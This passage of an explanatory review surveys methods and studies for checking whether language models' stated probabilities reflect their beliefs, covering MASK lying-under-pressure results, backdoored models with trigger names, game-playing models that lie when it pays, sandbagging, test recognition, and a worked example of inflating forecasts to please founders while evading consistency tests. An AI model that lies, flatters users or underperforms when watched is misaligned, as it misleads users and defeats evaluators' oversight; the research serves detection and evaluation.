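The purpose may still have affected the ratings after the cutoff. The near-zero difference means only that any changes no longer helped predict returns, and in a separate forecasting test they made the predictions slightly worse. The later period covers just 15 months, and in the researchers' main regression the contrast between the two periods was only just significant (p = 0.046). They found a similar pattern with Google's Gemini 2.5 and when they used ratings of competition to predict earnings.

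Leaving out the sentence that states the purpose isn't always enough to hide it. The effect was about as large when the prompt never stated the purpose but began with a short exchange about whether sentiment predicts stock returns. Telling the model to check its own rating for hindsight reduced the effect by about 45%. An evaluator therefore needs to ask the neutral question in a new conversation that gives no hint of the purpose. Testing a model on old launches could also make it look like a good forecaster when it is remembering what happened.

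### Neutral questions and statements under pressure

The MASK benchmark, by Ren and colleagues, compares a model's neutral answers about a fact with its statements under pressure. The researchers checked each neutral answer by asking three times and, for yes-or-no facts, adding two related questions. They applied pressure through situations in which the truth was inconvenient, such as writing a press statement for an organisation with something to hide. They excluded prompts that claimed to offer new evidence, because these could change what the model believed.

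Ten leading models of early 2025 contradicted their own beliefs in between 27% (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) and 63% (Grok 2) of cases. No model was plainly honest in more than 46% of cases, since models also often gave evasive answers or had no consistent belief. The researchers also told GPT-4o to drop its role and asked whether its previous answer had been a lie. Its replies agreed with the benchmark in 83.6% of cases, which suggests that most of these contradictions weren't scoring errors.

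Scale Labs' *MASK* leaderboard scores the honesty of later models as the percentage of 500 private test cases in which they didn't lie. The highest score is about 96%. Claude Sonnet 4, which reasoned at length before answering, scored 95%, compared with 53% for a May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1 and 43% for Mistral Medium 3. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 72% without extended reasoning and 82% with it. These models are now old, but their results show that lying under pressure doesn't inevitably increase as models improve.

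The score counts a response as not lying if it was evasive or came from a model without a clear belief. According to Scale Labs, these made up between 25% and 35% of responses, so a score of 96% doesn't mean that a model told the truth in 96% of cases. The rule favours models that give inconsistent answers to neutral questions. Larger models answered these questions more consistently, so the rule may partly explain the earlier finding that models trained with more computing power were less honest.

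The benchmark also combines different kinds of pressure. In most categories, 15% to 25% of the prompts included a direct request to contradict the model's belief, as did about half of those in the disinformation category. A model that writes a false statement on request may be following an instruction, which is different from inflating a forecast because the founder hopes for good news.

MASK avoids disputed questions, so it would exclude most forecasts. An evaluator could adapt the method by comparing probabilities instead of looking for contradictions. If a model gives a company a 60% chance of success when asked neutrally and an 80% chance when answering its eager founder, both answers predict success, so a test that recorded only "success" or "failure" would not detect the change.

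### Rescoring an answer in a fresh context

An evaluator can also show a model its own earlier answer after removing the instruction that produced it. Asad, Obadinma and colleagues (2026), in *Confidently Deceptive*, did this with three open models. Each model first answered a question and gave two ratings. A *truth rating* described how likely the answer was to be correct, and a *commitment rating* described how firmly the model could defend it if challenged. (The researchers call the truth rating "belief", but it is a report like any other.)

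A separate AI monitor read the reasoning and flagged answers that seemed intended to mislead. It flagged 27% of Qwen3-32B's answers to MASK questions, 22% of GLM-4.7-Flash's and 8% of GPT-OSS-20B's when the prompts had no added instruction to say anything false. For Qwen and GLM, the average commitment rating was higher than the average truth rating on flagged answers and lower on unflagged ones. A single confidence question might therefore get a high number for an answer the model rates as probably false.

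Asad and colleagues then put the original question and answer into a new conversation, without the earlier instruction or ratings, and asked the same model to rate the answer's truth. Qwen and GLM gave flagged answers average ratings of 0.16 to 0.56, compared with 0.77 to 0.81 for unflagged ones. Answers the models had been told to make false also received low ratings. On MASK and a second benchmark of conflicting motives, removing those instructions usually raised the ratings, but only to between 0.07 and 0.27.

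The new conversation probably removed less pressure than it seems to. When nobody had asked for a falsehood, the instruction it left out had only told the model to arrive at an answer. The pressure came from the situation described in the question, which the new conversation still included. The low ratings still help distinguish flagged answers from unflagged ones. If an evaluator picked one of each at random from Qwen's MASK answers, the flagged one would have the lower original truth rating about 86% of the time.

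This check misses some false answers. Asad and colleagues tested models that other researchers had trained to answer falsely when a prompt contained an irrelevant trigger, such as a woman's name. Two of these models gave their false answers average truth ratings of 0.84 and 0.87. One model's ratings distinguished false answers from correct ones about as well as chance. The trigger was still present when the models gave these ratings. Removing it might have lowered the ratings, but an evaluator would first have to know what the trigger was.

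To check the founder's forecast this way, an evaluator could show the model the plan and the 80% figure in a new conversation and ask whether the figure is too high. Seeing the figure may pull the model's answer toward it, so the evaluator should also ask for a forecast in a conversation that doesn't mention it.

### When misrepresentation pays

The evaluator doesn't have to infer a belief if the model is describing something it has just done. In *Do Large Language Models Exhibit Spontaneous Rational Deception?*, Taylor and Bergen (2025) had eight models play simple games in which the model chose A or B and then sent the other player a message. They counted the message as deception if it named the option the model hadn't chosen. The instructions for the basic game didn't mention lying.

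The basic game was matching pennies. One player wins if the two choices match and the other wins if they differ, so a player can gain by misleading the other. Taylor and Bergen removed the benefit of lying in two ways, by setting every payoff to zero or by having the other player choose before the model sent its message. In another version, they reminded the model that lying is morally wrong. They ran each version 144 times.

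| Model | Lying could pay | All payoffs zero | Other player had already chosen | Reminder that lying is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 49% | 22% | 17% | 40% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 28% | 3% | 3% | 10% |
| Claude Sonnet | 28% | 7% | 9% | 10% |
| Claude Opus | 22% | 3% | 3% | 9% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 16% | 1% | 0% | 0% |

All five models lied significantly less when lying couldn't help them. The change in turn order is the more convincing test because it kept the payoffs the same, and a reflex to misstate choices wouldn't depend on whether the other player had already moved. The three models not shown lied in at most 8% of trials in any of these games.

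Results from a cooperative game were less clear. The players did best if they both chose A, while B was the safe option. Only Claude Opus lied significantly less in this game than in matching pennies. In 164 of the 172 lies across all eight models, the model claimed to choose A but chose B. That could be a way of encouraging the other player to cooperate while avoiding the risk of choosing A.

These models date from 2024 or earlier, and the payoffs were only numbers in a prompt. The models may have been imitating bluffing from descriptions of similar games in their training data. Still, the experiment shows that a model can misrepresent its choice more often when doing so would serve its assigned interest, even if nobody asks it to lie.

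Researchers have also studied models' reports of their own abilities when a high score might lead to retraining or prevent deployment. *Propensities Please* (2026) includes tests that describe such consequences and instruct the model to underperform. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), one team trained some models to underperform on certain tests and another team tried to identify them. Because the researchers deliberately produced the behaviour, this work doesn't show how common it is in ordinary models. Measuring how far a model has understated an ability is also difficult if the evaluator doesn't know how well the model could have done.

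### When a model recognises the test

A model may behave differently if it recognises that someone is testing it. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) points out that this could make its behaviour look better than it would be in ordinary use, or worse if the model concludes that its actions have no real consequences. The evaluator therefore can't correct for this effect without knowing its direction.

Evidence is mixed on how much recognising a test affects a model's behaviour. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) describes work by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests AI models for deception. Suppressing a model's reasoning about its situation, including whether it was in a test, increased covert misbehaviour, while adding reasoning about being in a test reduced it. But *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites another study in which adding or removing statements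 about being in a test had at most small effects on the answers of open reasoning models. It also cites evidence that knowledge about tests can change a model's behaviour even when the model doesn't mention it, so an evaluator can't rule out this effect by reading the model's reasoning. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), one outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment of a model's alignment because the model seemed to recognise the test.

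The controls can't show whether a model has recognised the test. A model that recognised the launch-plan test and ignored every added sentence would report 60% each time and appear to have no motive. Extra controls may make recognition more likely, because a coin toss rarely decides whether ten people at a company keep their jobs. An evaluator could make the test less obvious by starting with real requests and changing one ordinary detail, such as whether the founder or an investor is asking.

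The neutral question may also give the model a motive to report something other than its belief, in which case the comparison measures the difference between the effects of two motives. Suppose the model believes 60% and tells an eager founder 80%, a shift of 0.98 in log-odds. If the neutral question looks like an exam, the model might cautiously answer 50%, and the evaluator would overestimate the founder's effect at 1.39. If the neutral question still prompts the model to be somewhat encouraging and it answers 70%, the evaluator would underestimate the effect at 0.54.

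## Comparing what a model says with what it chooses

An evaluator who suspects that a motive has shifted a model's forecasts can compare them with the choices the model makes from the same information. Suppose a model gives each of 100 launches a 70% chance of success, and 70 succeed. In separate conversations, it advises 50 of the founders to hire now and the other 50 to wait. If 40 launches succeed in the first group but only 30 in the second, the advice contains information about the launches that the forecasts left out.

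As in the earlier example of enthusiastic and gloomy founders, the model may have adjusted its forecasts to suit each founder's mood but based its advice on what it believed. A mismatch between reports and choices can have other causes, such as noise in the reports or mistakes in turning a probability into a decision.

### Bets, searches and challenges

*Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough* (Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues, 2025) compared the confidence of seven models with three kinds of choice. The models included GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and three smaller open models.

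The first choice was a bet on each of 366 questions about future events from Metaculus, a forecasting website. The researchers measured each model's confidence that the event would happen. In a separate prompt, they gave the model the Metaculus probability as a market price and told it to bet part of an imaginary $100 according to its own estimate. A model that is 60% confident should bet on YES if the price implies 45%. If the price implies 75%, it should bet on NO, even though it thinks the event will probably happen.

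Each model bet on the side that its confidence favoured in at most 79% of cases, and the GPT models bet against that side more often than not. Models mostly chose the same side whether the prompt told them to maximise their expected winnings or to bet more cautiously, so the bets weren't random. Most models could also do the arithmetic, since six of the seven always bet on the right side in a warm-up with a fair coin and a mispriced market. But neither side of a fair coin is more likely, so the warm-up couldn't reveal a habit of betting on the more likely outcome instead of the underpriced one.

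Some of the mismatch may come from the study's design, because the models saw the market price only when they bet, and the price could change their estimates. Suppose a model reports 60%, then learns that the market price is 45% and revises its estimate to 47%. It should still bet on YES, but if its estimates vary by about five points from one attempt to the next, it will bet on NO about a third of the time.

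One of the two confidence measures could also make a consistent model look inconsistent. This measure was the probability that the model would answer "T" rather than "F" when asked whether the event would happen. A model that believes the event has a 35% chance should nearly always answer "F", so its measured confidence would be near zero. If the market puts the chance at 25%, the model should bet on YES, but that bet would seem to contradict its measured confidence. The other measure, a stated probability, avoids this problem.

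For the second choice, the models answered 400 trivia questions and could use a search tool. The prompt described the tool as reliable and told them to search only if they were unsure. Pal and colleagues sorted the questions into ten groups by confidence and checked whether the models searched less often as their confidence rose, so they didn't have to assume a threshold for "unsure". Most models did to some extent, but Mistral's search rate was almost unrelated to its stated confidence, and Llama's was almost unrelated to its token-probability confidence.

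The third choice was whether to keep an answer after a user called it incorrect. A consistent model should be most willing to give up the answers it is least confident in. The score is 1 if the rate of keeping answers rises with confidence at every step. GPT-4o mini averaged 0.88 across four sets of questions, GPT-4o 0.84 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.44. The score depends only on the order of the ten groups, so a model whose rate rises from 80% to 89% in equal steps scores the same as one whose rate rises from 5% to 95%.

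The scores also depended heavily on how the researchers measured confidence. On one set of factual questions, Llama scored 0.64 when they measured its confidence by repeated sampling and −0.89 when they used token probabilities. Llama responded to the challenges the same way in both cases, so at least one measure must have been a poor indicator of whatever determined its responses.

Pal and colleagues consider two explanations plausible. The methods for measuring confidence may miss the belief that a model acts on, or the model may have no stable confidence that guides all its choices. They also found that better-calibrated models were not reliably more consistent. The average correlation between calibration and consistency was 0.17, but with only seven models that estimate is imprecise. *Confident at the moment of action* (2026) points out that calibration and consistency are separate properties.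 A model that reports 90% confidence and always acts on it is consistent, but it is poorly calibrated if the event happens only half the time.

### Testing choices without knowing the preferences

An evaluator has to assume what a model is trying to achieve in order to judge whether its bet fits its belief. A model that refuses a bet that looks good given its stated belief may have misstated that belief, or it may dislike risk. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) presents two tests that avoid this assumption.

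The first is a test of *sufficiency*. A report is sufficient if it contains all the information about the outcome that the model's choices reveal. Once an observer knows the report, learning the choice should not change the probability of the outcome:

P(success given report and choice) = P(success given report)

The second is *monotonicity*. As the reported probability of success rises, the model's choices should shift toward actions that are worth more if the launch succeeds.

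In the invented results below, a model forecasts 300 launches and, in separate conversations, advises each founder to hire or wait.

| Report | Launches | Advised to hire | Success rate if advised to hire | Success rate if advised to wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 100 | 20 | 40% | 40% |
| 70% | 100 | 50 | 80% | 60% |
| 90% | 100 | 80 | 90% | 90% |

The reports of 40% and 90% pass the test of sufficiency because the advice adds nothing to them, but the report of 70% fails. An observer who also sees the advice can raise that estimate to 80% or lower it to 60%, depending on the advice. This reduces the average Brier penalty for those launches from 0.21 to 0.20, about 5%.

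The evaluator doesn't need to know how much the model values a successful launch or dislikes wasted hiring. These preferences affect how often the model recommends hiring for a given belief about a launch's chances, but they don't help it pick out which of the launches it considers equally promising will succeed. If the founders it tells to hire do better than others with the same forecast, something connected with success must have influenced the advice but not the forecast.

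Yamin and colleagues proved this for a broad class of "near-rational" decision-makers, who needn't always choose the best action. Such an agent chooses each action a with a probability q(a), and picks these probabilities to maximise

sum over actions of [q(a) × expected value of a] − C(q)

C can be any strictly convex function, which means roughly that its value for a mixture of actions is lower than the average of its values for the extremes being mixed. Different versions of C describe agents that make random slips, have hidden tastes or stay close to a default. In every version, the details of a case affect the choice only through the belief, so two cases with the same belief have the same choice probabilities. Sufficiency also holds for people who fear losses more than they value gains, or who treat small probabilities as larger than they are.

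The table passes the monotonicity test because the share of founders advised to hire rises from 20% to 50% to 80%. No fixed preferences could explain shares of 20%, 50% and 35%, because hiring would have to become more attractive and then less attractive as success became more likely.

With three or more actions, a model can choose some of them more often and then less often as its reported chance of success rises, without violating monotonicity. It might advise waiting when the reported chance is low, ask for more information when it is moderate and advise hiring when it is high. The evaluator therefore gives each action a score between 0 and 1 for how much better it is after a success than after a failure, such as 0 for waiting, 0.5 for asking and 1 for hiring. The choices pass if at least one set of scores makes the average score rise with the report. The *margin* is the smallest rise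 in average score between neighbouring groups of reports, using the scores that make this smallest rise as large as possible. In the table, the margin is 0.3.

A model can easily pass either test alone. For example, a model that reports random numbers and chooses at random passes the sufficiency test, because neither its reports nor its choices contain any information. But together the tests are as strong as any that an evaluator could run using only reports, choices and outcomes, without knowing anything about the model's preferences. Yamin and colleagues proved that if a model passes both, some near-rational agent that believes the reported probabilities would produce exactly the same data.

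The argument assumes that the model's preferences depend only on its action and the outcome. Suppose a model advises enthusiastic founders to hire, but only to please them, and enthusiastic founders happen to succeed more often. The advice then contains information about success that may be missing from the forecast, even though the model never used enthusiasm as evidence. An observer couldn't tell this model from one that saw the evidence and left it out of its report. Yamin and colleagues therefore treat anything in the choices that predicts the outcome as part of the belief.

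### Four medical tasks

Yamin and colleagues applied the tests to GPT-5 with minimal and with high reasoning, DeepSeek R1, and Llama 4 Scout, a smaller open model. The tasks were to judge whether a patient had structural heart disease, diabetes or a fever, or whether a crying infant had colic. The heart and diabetes cases came from real patient data, and the fever and colic cases came from probability models built by a paediatric expert. For each task, they drew 200 cases and repeated the questions five times.

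The researchers asked the model in one conversation for the probability that the patient had the condition. In a separate conversation, they asked whether it could make a decision, and what it would decide if it had to. They used these last two answers to classify the model's action as diagnosing the condition, ruling it out or deferring.

Sufficiency failed in all 16 combinations of model and task, according to a statistical test of whether the action and the outcome shared information beyond the report. To measure how much this mattered, the researchers trained one program to predict the outcome from the report and another to predict it from both the report and the action. The table shows how much adding the action reduced the average squared error.

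| Model | Average reduction in error | Combinations with a clear reduction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 6.2% | 1 of 4 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 4.9% | 3 of 4 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 5.1% | 1 of 4 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 15.2% | 3 of 4 |

(A clear reduction here means that the 95% confidence interval lay entirely above zero.)

Yamin and colleagues call the gaps small for the strongest models, but a reduction in error of about 5% can reflect a large difference in outcomes. In the founder's table, the advice reduced the error of the 70% reports by about that much by separating launches whose success rates differed by 20 points. The gaps also varied by condition. Taking actions into account reduced the error by an average of 16% for heart disease and only 2% for fever. For diabetes, it helped a great deal with Llama and hardly at all with the other models.

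Choices usually followed the reports. In nine of the 16 combinations, they clearly tracked the reported probability. In six, the data were consistent with monotonicity, but the margin could have been zero. In the remaining one, Llama on fever, the choices violated monotonicity. Diabetes gave the weakest results, with an average margin of 0.01.

These failures of sufficiency could result from noise in the reports, even if the models withheld nothing. When the researchers repeated a question, the reported probability varied with a standard deviation of about ten points. Suppose a model believes 60% about some patients and 80% about others. With that much noise, some patients from each group will get a report of 70%, and the model's decision in a separate conversation will help to tell them apart. The decision then adds information because a single report is an imprecise measure of the belief.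 An evaluator could check for this by averaging many reports on each patient before running the test.

The researchers also told the models that each forecast would be scored by its squared error. GPT-5's and DeepSeek's reports changed by about as much as they varied without the announcement. Llama's typically changed by 22 points, compared with about ten without it. Announcing a scoring rule can therefore change a weaker model's reports substantially, but the change doesn't show which report was closer to the model's belief.

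### Whether a forecast matches its parts

Reports can also contradict each other. Suppose a model gives a launch a 60% chance of success. Asked separately, it gives a 40% chance that a rival will launch first, a 30% chance of success if that happens and a 70% chance if it doesn't. Averaging the two conditional forecasts by how likely each case is gives

0.4 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.54

so the direct forecast is six points too high to fit the others.

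Yamin and colleagues ran this test on the medical tasks by asking about a patient attribute missing from the description, such as age group. The models' forecasts were usually much less consistent with one another than those of a simple statistical program trained on the true probabilities. No model always did best, and models whose choices matched their reports well didn't necessarily make consistent forecasts, since a decision-maker can act faithfully on beliefs that are slightly inconsistent.

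Newer models do better, at least on carefully constructed questions. In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) tested seven recent models on questions where they had to infer a hidden fact, such as whether a news source was careful, from records. Each part of the calculation came from a separate conversation. On average, the direct forecasts of GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 differed from the averages of their conditional forecasts by less than two percentage points. Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Haiku 5.5 had average gaps of 0.26 and 0.37 in log-odds, or roughly six and nine percentage points near 50%.

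Potash also asked some questions in three wordings to separate noise from lasting contradictions. GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had the same average gap, but most of GLM's gap came from answers that changed with the wording, so averaging several answers would reduce it. Gemini's contradictions more often persisted across wordings.

In every model, direct forecasts tended to be less accurate on questions with larger gaps, with rank correlations between 0.40 and 0.62. Part of this relationship is unavoidable, because two estimates that are far apart can't both be close to the truth. But evaluators can still use the gap to decide which forecasts to check, because they can calculate it before anyone knows the outcome.

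The test is much less useful for finding a motive that affects every question. If the model adds ten points to each forecast of success, the direct forecast and the average of the conditional ones rise by the same amount, so the gap between them doesn't change. Suppose instead that the model's beliefs are consistent, with conditional probabilities of 30% and 70% and an overall probability of 54%, and that it adds 0.98 in log-odds to each forecast of success. The direct forecast becomes 76% and the average of the conditional forecasts becomes 73%. Both are about 20 points higher than the model believes, but they differ by only three points. The test works better if the founder's hopes affect the main question and not the detailed ones.

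### One belief behind sixteen answers

Yamin and colleagues compared each choice with a single report. Smolin and Wilder instead treated every answer, including the stated probability, as a noisy sign of one underlying belief. (Wilder worked on both studies.) They tested nine models, ranging from the small Gemma 3 4B to GPT-5.6 Terra, on 500 cases in each of three areas:

- whether a patient has chronic kidney disease, using data from a US health survey
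- whether a certain player is the werewolf in Werewolf, a game in which players with hidden roles try to identify an enemy among them
- which of two conditions in a social-science experiment produced the higher average result

For every case, each model answered 16 questions. These are the versions for kidney disease.

| Type of question | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | 3 | State a number, pick a phrase such as "somewhat likely", or pick a range |
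| Plain decision | 1 | Should this patient be screened? |
| Decision with a threshold | 4 | Screen if the chance of disease is at least 33% |
| Decision with costs | 4 | Missing a case is twice as bad as screening a healthy patient |
| Bet | 4 | Win 2 points if the patient has the disease, lose 1 if not |

In the examples in the last three rows, a model that tries only to maximise its expected score should answer "yes" when the probability is above one-third.

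For each yes-or-no question, Smolin and Wilder assumed that

log-odds of answering "yes" = a + b × log-odds of belief

They estimated a and b separately for each question and required b to be positive, so that a higher belief always made "yes" more likely. The larger b is, the more sharply the model's decision depends on its belief. Suppose a model is equally likely to answer "yes" or "no" when its belief is one-third. If b is 4, it will say "yes" 6% of the time at a belief of 20% and 94% of the time at 50%. If b is 1, those figures are 33% and 67%, so each decision is much weaker evidence of the belief.

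The researchers estimated these numbers from one set of cases and tested them on others. For each new case, they inferred the belief from the three probability answers and used it to predict the 13 decisions, then inferred it from the decisions and predicted the probability answers. For two cases that a capable model answered differently, the predictions gave the correct order 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Predictions for less capable models were much less accurate.

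The formula's simplicity matters because a formula with enough freedom can fit almost anything. Giving each model two hidden numbers per case instead of one, or using a more flexible curve, barely changed the predictions. For the most capable models, the method also predicted decisions well in an area or for a type of question it had not been fitted to.

In the best models, a single stated probability had over 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers together, measured by how far the predictions beat guessing. For example, if the other answers together ranked 90% of pairs correctly, the stated probability alone would rank at least 86% correctly. An evaluator of these models could therefore often ask one question instead of 16, although the stated probability was a poorer substitute in weaker models.

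The questions with stated thresholds can reveal that a model's reports and decisions use different scales, which the sufficiency test misses. Suppose a model inflates every report by 0.98 in log-odds but bases its decisions on its actual beliefs. Each report still corresponds to exactly one belief, so the choices add no information and the model passes the sufficiency test. But if the instructions say to screen at 33%, the model will switch to screening only when its reports reach 57%.

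GPT-5.6 Terra's decisions changed close to the thresholds in its instructions, so there was little sign of a mismatch between its stated beliefs and its choices. Weaker models changed their decisions at different levels of belief depending on the wording, and they often needed a stronger belief to accept a bet than to make the equivalent decision without one. This could be a mistake or caution about betting, so it doesn't prove that their reports were false.

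Smolin and Wilder also checked whether decisions contained information about the true outcome beyond the inferred belief. In the most capable models, learning the decision would change the estimated probability of the outcome by an average of less than about two percentage points for kidney disease and less than about five for Werewolf. This test was easier to pass than Yamin and colleagues' test, because the inferred belief was based on all 16 answers, including the decision itself, and could already include information that the stated probability lacked.

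### Why the studies disagree

Pal and colleagues saw models frequently bet against their own confidence, while Smolin and Wilder could predict most of a model's decisions from its reports. The difference is probably due partly to which models they tested. Pal and colleagues tested GPT-4o and others from 2024 and 2025, and the older and smaller models in Smolin and Wilder's study were much less consistent than GPT-5.6. But capability doesn't fully explain the difference, since Gemini 2.5 Pro responded to challenges less consistently than GPT-4o mini.

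The studies also defined success differently. Suppose a model accepts a bet at 2-to-1 odds only when its belief is above 50%, even though the odds justify accepting above 33%. A check of each bet against its odds would count every refusal as a contradiction when the model's belief is between 33% and 50%. Smolin and Wilder's method would identify the 50% threshold and predict the model's bets well. Both results would be correct, because the model's bets depend on its beliefs in an orderly way, but a user who expected them to follow the odds would predict some of them wrongly.

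The studies also differed in the information the models received. In Smolin and Wilder's study, the model saw the same patient or game each time, and the odds of the bet gave no information about the case. Pal and colleagues showed their models market prices, which could change a model's belief between the report and the bet. A belief can also change when a model reasons about the same case again. Smolin and Wilder could usually predict a decision better from a report that followed the same written reasoning as the decision than from one that followed different reasoning.

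It is still unclear how far this consistency extends beyond single decisions about a well-described case. In tests where models could decline to answer, Kumaran and colleagues found that confidence influenced whether models answered. But Wang and colleagues found that models kept answering even when their stated confidence was too low to justify the risk.

Longer tasks give a model more chances to fail to act on its beliefs. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, move through a small maze drawn in text, where it had to collect a key, pass through a door and reach a goal. In three failures they examined, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its way and then walked into the wall. The model had no apparent reason to misreport the wall, so it seems to have believed its report but failed to act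 on it.

Researchers estimated a model's beliefs about a maze from its internal activity and its preferences from its moves, then calculated how much value each move lost compared with the best move under the estimated beliefs. The average loss fell from 0.47 when the model had to move immediately to 0.27 when it could reason first, even though its estimated beliefs became less certain. The size of this improvement is doubtful, because the estimated preferences predicted only 45% of the model's moves after reasoning, with four directions to choose from. But if reasoning does bring actions closer to beliefs, an evaluator should let the model reason before both the report and the choice.

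### Misreports that would pass

The methods in these studies can all miss an agent that reports a false number and also bases its choices on it, because the choices will then match the report. Yamin and colleagues state that their tests could not rule out deliberate misreporting by a sufficiently sophisticated agent.

Suppose a model wants founders to launch. It believes a launch has a 60% chance of success, but it tells the founder 80% and gives the hiring advice that would be right if it believed 80%. If it does the same for every launch, its advice adds no information to its reports, and it recommends hiring more often as the reported probability rises, so it passes both tests. It would also pass a check against stated thresholds, because it applies them to the inflated number.

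The model can arrive at 80% in both conversations without remembering what it told the founder, if the same motive affects both. A learned reflex could produce the same result without any plan. Smolin and Wilder's method would then infer a belief of 80%, because 80% best explains the answers. On the working definition of belief used here, the model believes 80% in that setting, and the evaluator would need a different setting to find the 60%.

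A model can also pass the test of sufficiency by leaving evidence out of both its reports and its choices. In the example of the 100 launches, the model's hiring advice showed that it had left evidence out of its reports, because the advice separated the stronger launches from the weaker ones. If the model had reported 70% for every launch and given its hiring advice at random, its choices would not have shown that it could tell the launches apart. The test compares a report only with the information the model uses in its choices, which may be less than the information it has.

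These tests therefore work best when a motive distorts the model's forecast but not its choices, as when the forecast varies with the founder's mood and the advice does not. When a motive distorts both, an evaluator can make the distortion harder to sustain by choosing a decision where the motive is likely to be weaker or to push the other way. For example, the evaluator could show the model the same launch plan and ask it to help a bank decide how much to lend. If the model recommends a loan that makes sense at a 60% chance of success but not at 80%, the founder has reason to doubt the 80% forecast. If the model uses 80% for the loan too, the evaluator may have to wait to see how many such launches succeed.

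## Checking forecasts against outcomes and over time

A founder's hopes may influence both a model's forecast for a launch and its advice, but customers decide whether the launch succeeds. An evaluator can therefore collect cases in which the model gave the same forecast and check whether the suspected motive predicts the outcomes. The motive shouldn't predict them if the forecasts reflect the evidence alone.

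Suppose a model gives 200 events a 70% chance. Half of the users hope their event will happen and half fear that it will.

| | Events | Forecast | Happened | Forecast minus frequency, in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User hoped for the event | 100 | 70% | 55% | +0.65 |
| User feared the event | 100 | 70% | 82% | −0.67 |
| All users | 200 | 70% | 68.5% | +0.07 |

If the model's beliefs were accurate, it shifted its forecasts by about 0.65 in log-odds toward the outcome the user hoped for. As with the enthusiastic and gloomy founders, good overall calibration hides the shift. The squared gap between forecast and frequency is only 0.0002 for all the events together, but it averages 0.018 within the separate groups. A reader who knew which outcome the user hoped for and how the forecasts shifted could replace the 70% with 55% or 82%, which would lower the average Brier penalty from 0.216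 to 0.198.

Forecasts by human crowds can have the same problem. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million resolved questions and contracts from four platforms. The forecasts generally matched how often events happened, but were systematically biased in some of the most consequential areas.

The evaluator doesn't need hundreds of forecasts of exactly 70%. To combine different forecasts, they can fit

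log-odds of event = a + b × log-odds of forecast + c × attitude

where attitude is 1 for hope and −1 for fear. The numbers a and b allow for general optimism and overconfidence, and c should be zero. In the example, it is −0.66.

A nonzero c doesn't prove that the model was pleasing its users. Users may fear an event for good reasons that the model's forecast didn't reflect. For example, a founder may fear a delay after watching the team miss its deadlines. Or users may mostly hope for product launches and fear illnesses, and the model may overestimate the probability of launches and underestimate that of illnesses whoever is asking. The evaluator can rule out both explanations by assigning the attitudes at random and asking about each event twice, once for a hopeful user and once for a fearful one.

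The difference between the forecasts a model gives hopeful and fearful users would reveal the motive without any outcomes, but the outcomes would show which forecast the motive had distorted. Suppose the events happen 55% of the time. If the model tells hopeful users 70% and fearful users 39%, it is shifting both forecasts by about the same amount. If it tells them 70% and 55%, it is distorting only the forecast for hopeful users.

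### Inferring costs from errors

Economists also use a forecaster's errors to estimate which mistakes the forecaster is trying to avoid. In *Estimation and Testing of Forecast Rationality under Flexible Loss*, Elliott, Timmermann and Komunjer (2005) asked which penalties for errors would make a series of forecasts rational. Their method doesn't require observing how the forecaster produced the forecasts.

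In a simple case, a model forecasts how many weeks a project will take. Each week that the project runs past the forecast costs the model α, and each week that it finishes early costs 1 − α. Adding a week to the forecast saves α if the project would overrun and costs 1 − α if it would finish early. At the best forecast these balance:

α × P(overrun) = (1 − α) × P(early), which gives P(early) = α

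If 80% of projects finish before the forecast date, the implied α is 0.8, and the model is forecasting as if an overrun were four times as bad as an early finish.

The same reasoning works for probabilities. Suppose the Brier penalty is w₁ times as large as usual when the event happens and w₀ times as large when it doesn't. The best report is then

log-odds of report = log-odds of belief + ln(w₁/w₀)

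A simple way to represent a motive is as a fixed addition to the log-odds. An addition of 0.65 means the model forecasts as if the penalty for an error of a given size were 1.9 times as large when the hoped-for event happened as when it didn't.

A model that treated errors in both directions as equally bad but overestimated favourable evidence by 0.65 would make identical forecasts. Elliott, Komunjer and Timmermann (2005), in *Biases in Macroeconomic Forecasts*, found this problem in research on economic surveys. Many studies had concluded that forecasters were irrational because their forecasts were biased. Elliott, Komunjer and Timmermann showed that standard tests have little ability to distinguish an irrational forecaster from one who considers errors in one direction slightly worse.

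An evaluator has to assume that a forecaster used its information well in order to infer its loss function, which is the weight it gives to each kind of error. But the evaluator has to know the loss function to tell whether the forecaster made a mistake. Patton and Timmermann showed that a test is still possible when the loss function is unknown, but it requires stronger assumptions about how the outcomes behave.

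More detailed records can narrow the possibilities. Suppose 80% of projects finish early because the model treats errors in one direction as worse than errors in the other by a fixed ratio. The share should then be about 80% whatever information the model had when it made the forecast. If the share is instead 95% when the team's previous project ran late and 65% when it didn't, no single ratio fits both. Either the model gave the earlier delay too much weight or the ratio changed from case to case. A motive to please users does change from case to case, so the evaluator has to decide beforehand which facts could affect it. For example, the founder's mood could affect it, but a delay the founder never mentioned probably couldn't.

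### Why honest revisions are unpredictable

An evaluator can also compare a model's earlier and later forecasts of the same event, without waiting for the outcome. A forecaster that expects to raise its forecast tomorrow should raise it today. The average of its possible later forecasts, weighted by how likely each is, should therefore equal its current forecast. Mathematicians call a sequence with this property a *martingale*.

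Suppose a model gives a launch a 60% chance of success before it has the result of a customer trial. The trial goes well for 80% of launches that later succeed and 40% of those that later fail.

| Trial result | Chance of this result | New forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 64% | 75% |
| Bad | 36% | 33% |

The forecast will probably rise, but a bad result would lower it by more than a good one would raise it. The weighted average is 0.64 × 75% + 0.36 × 33.3% = 60%.

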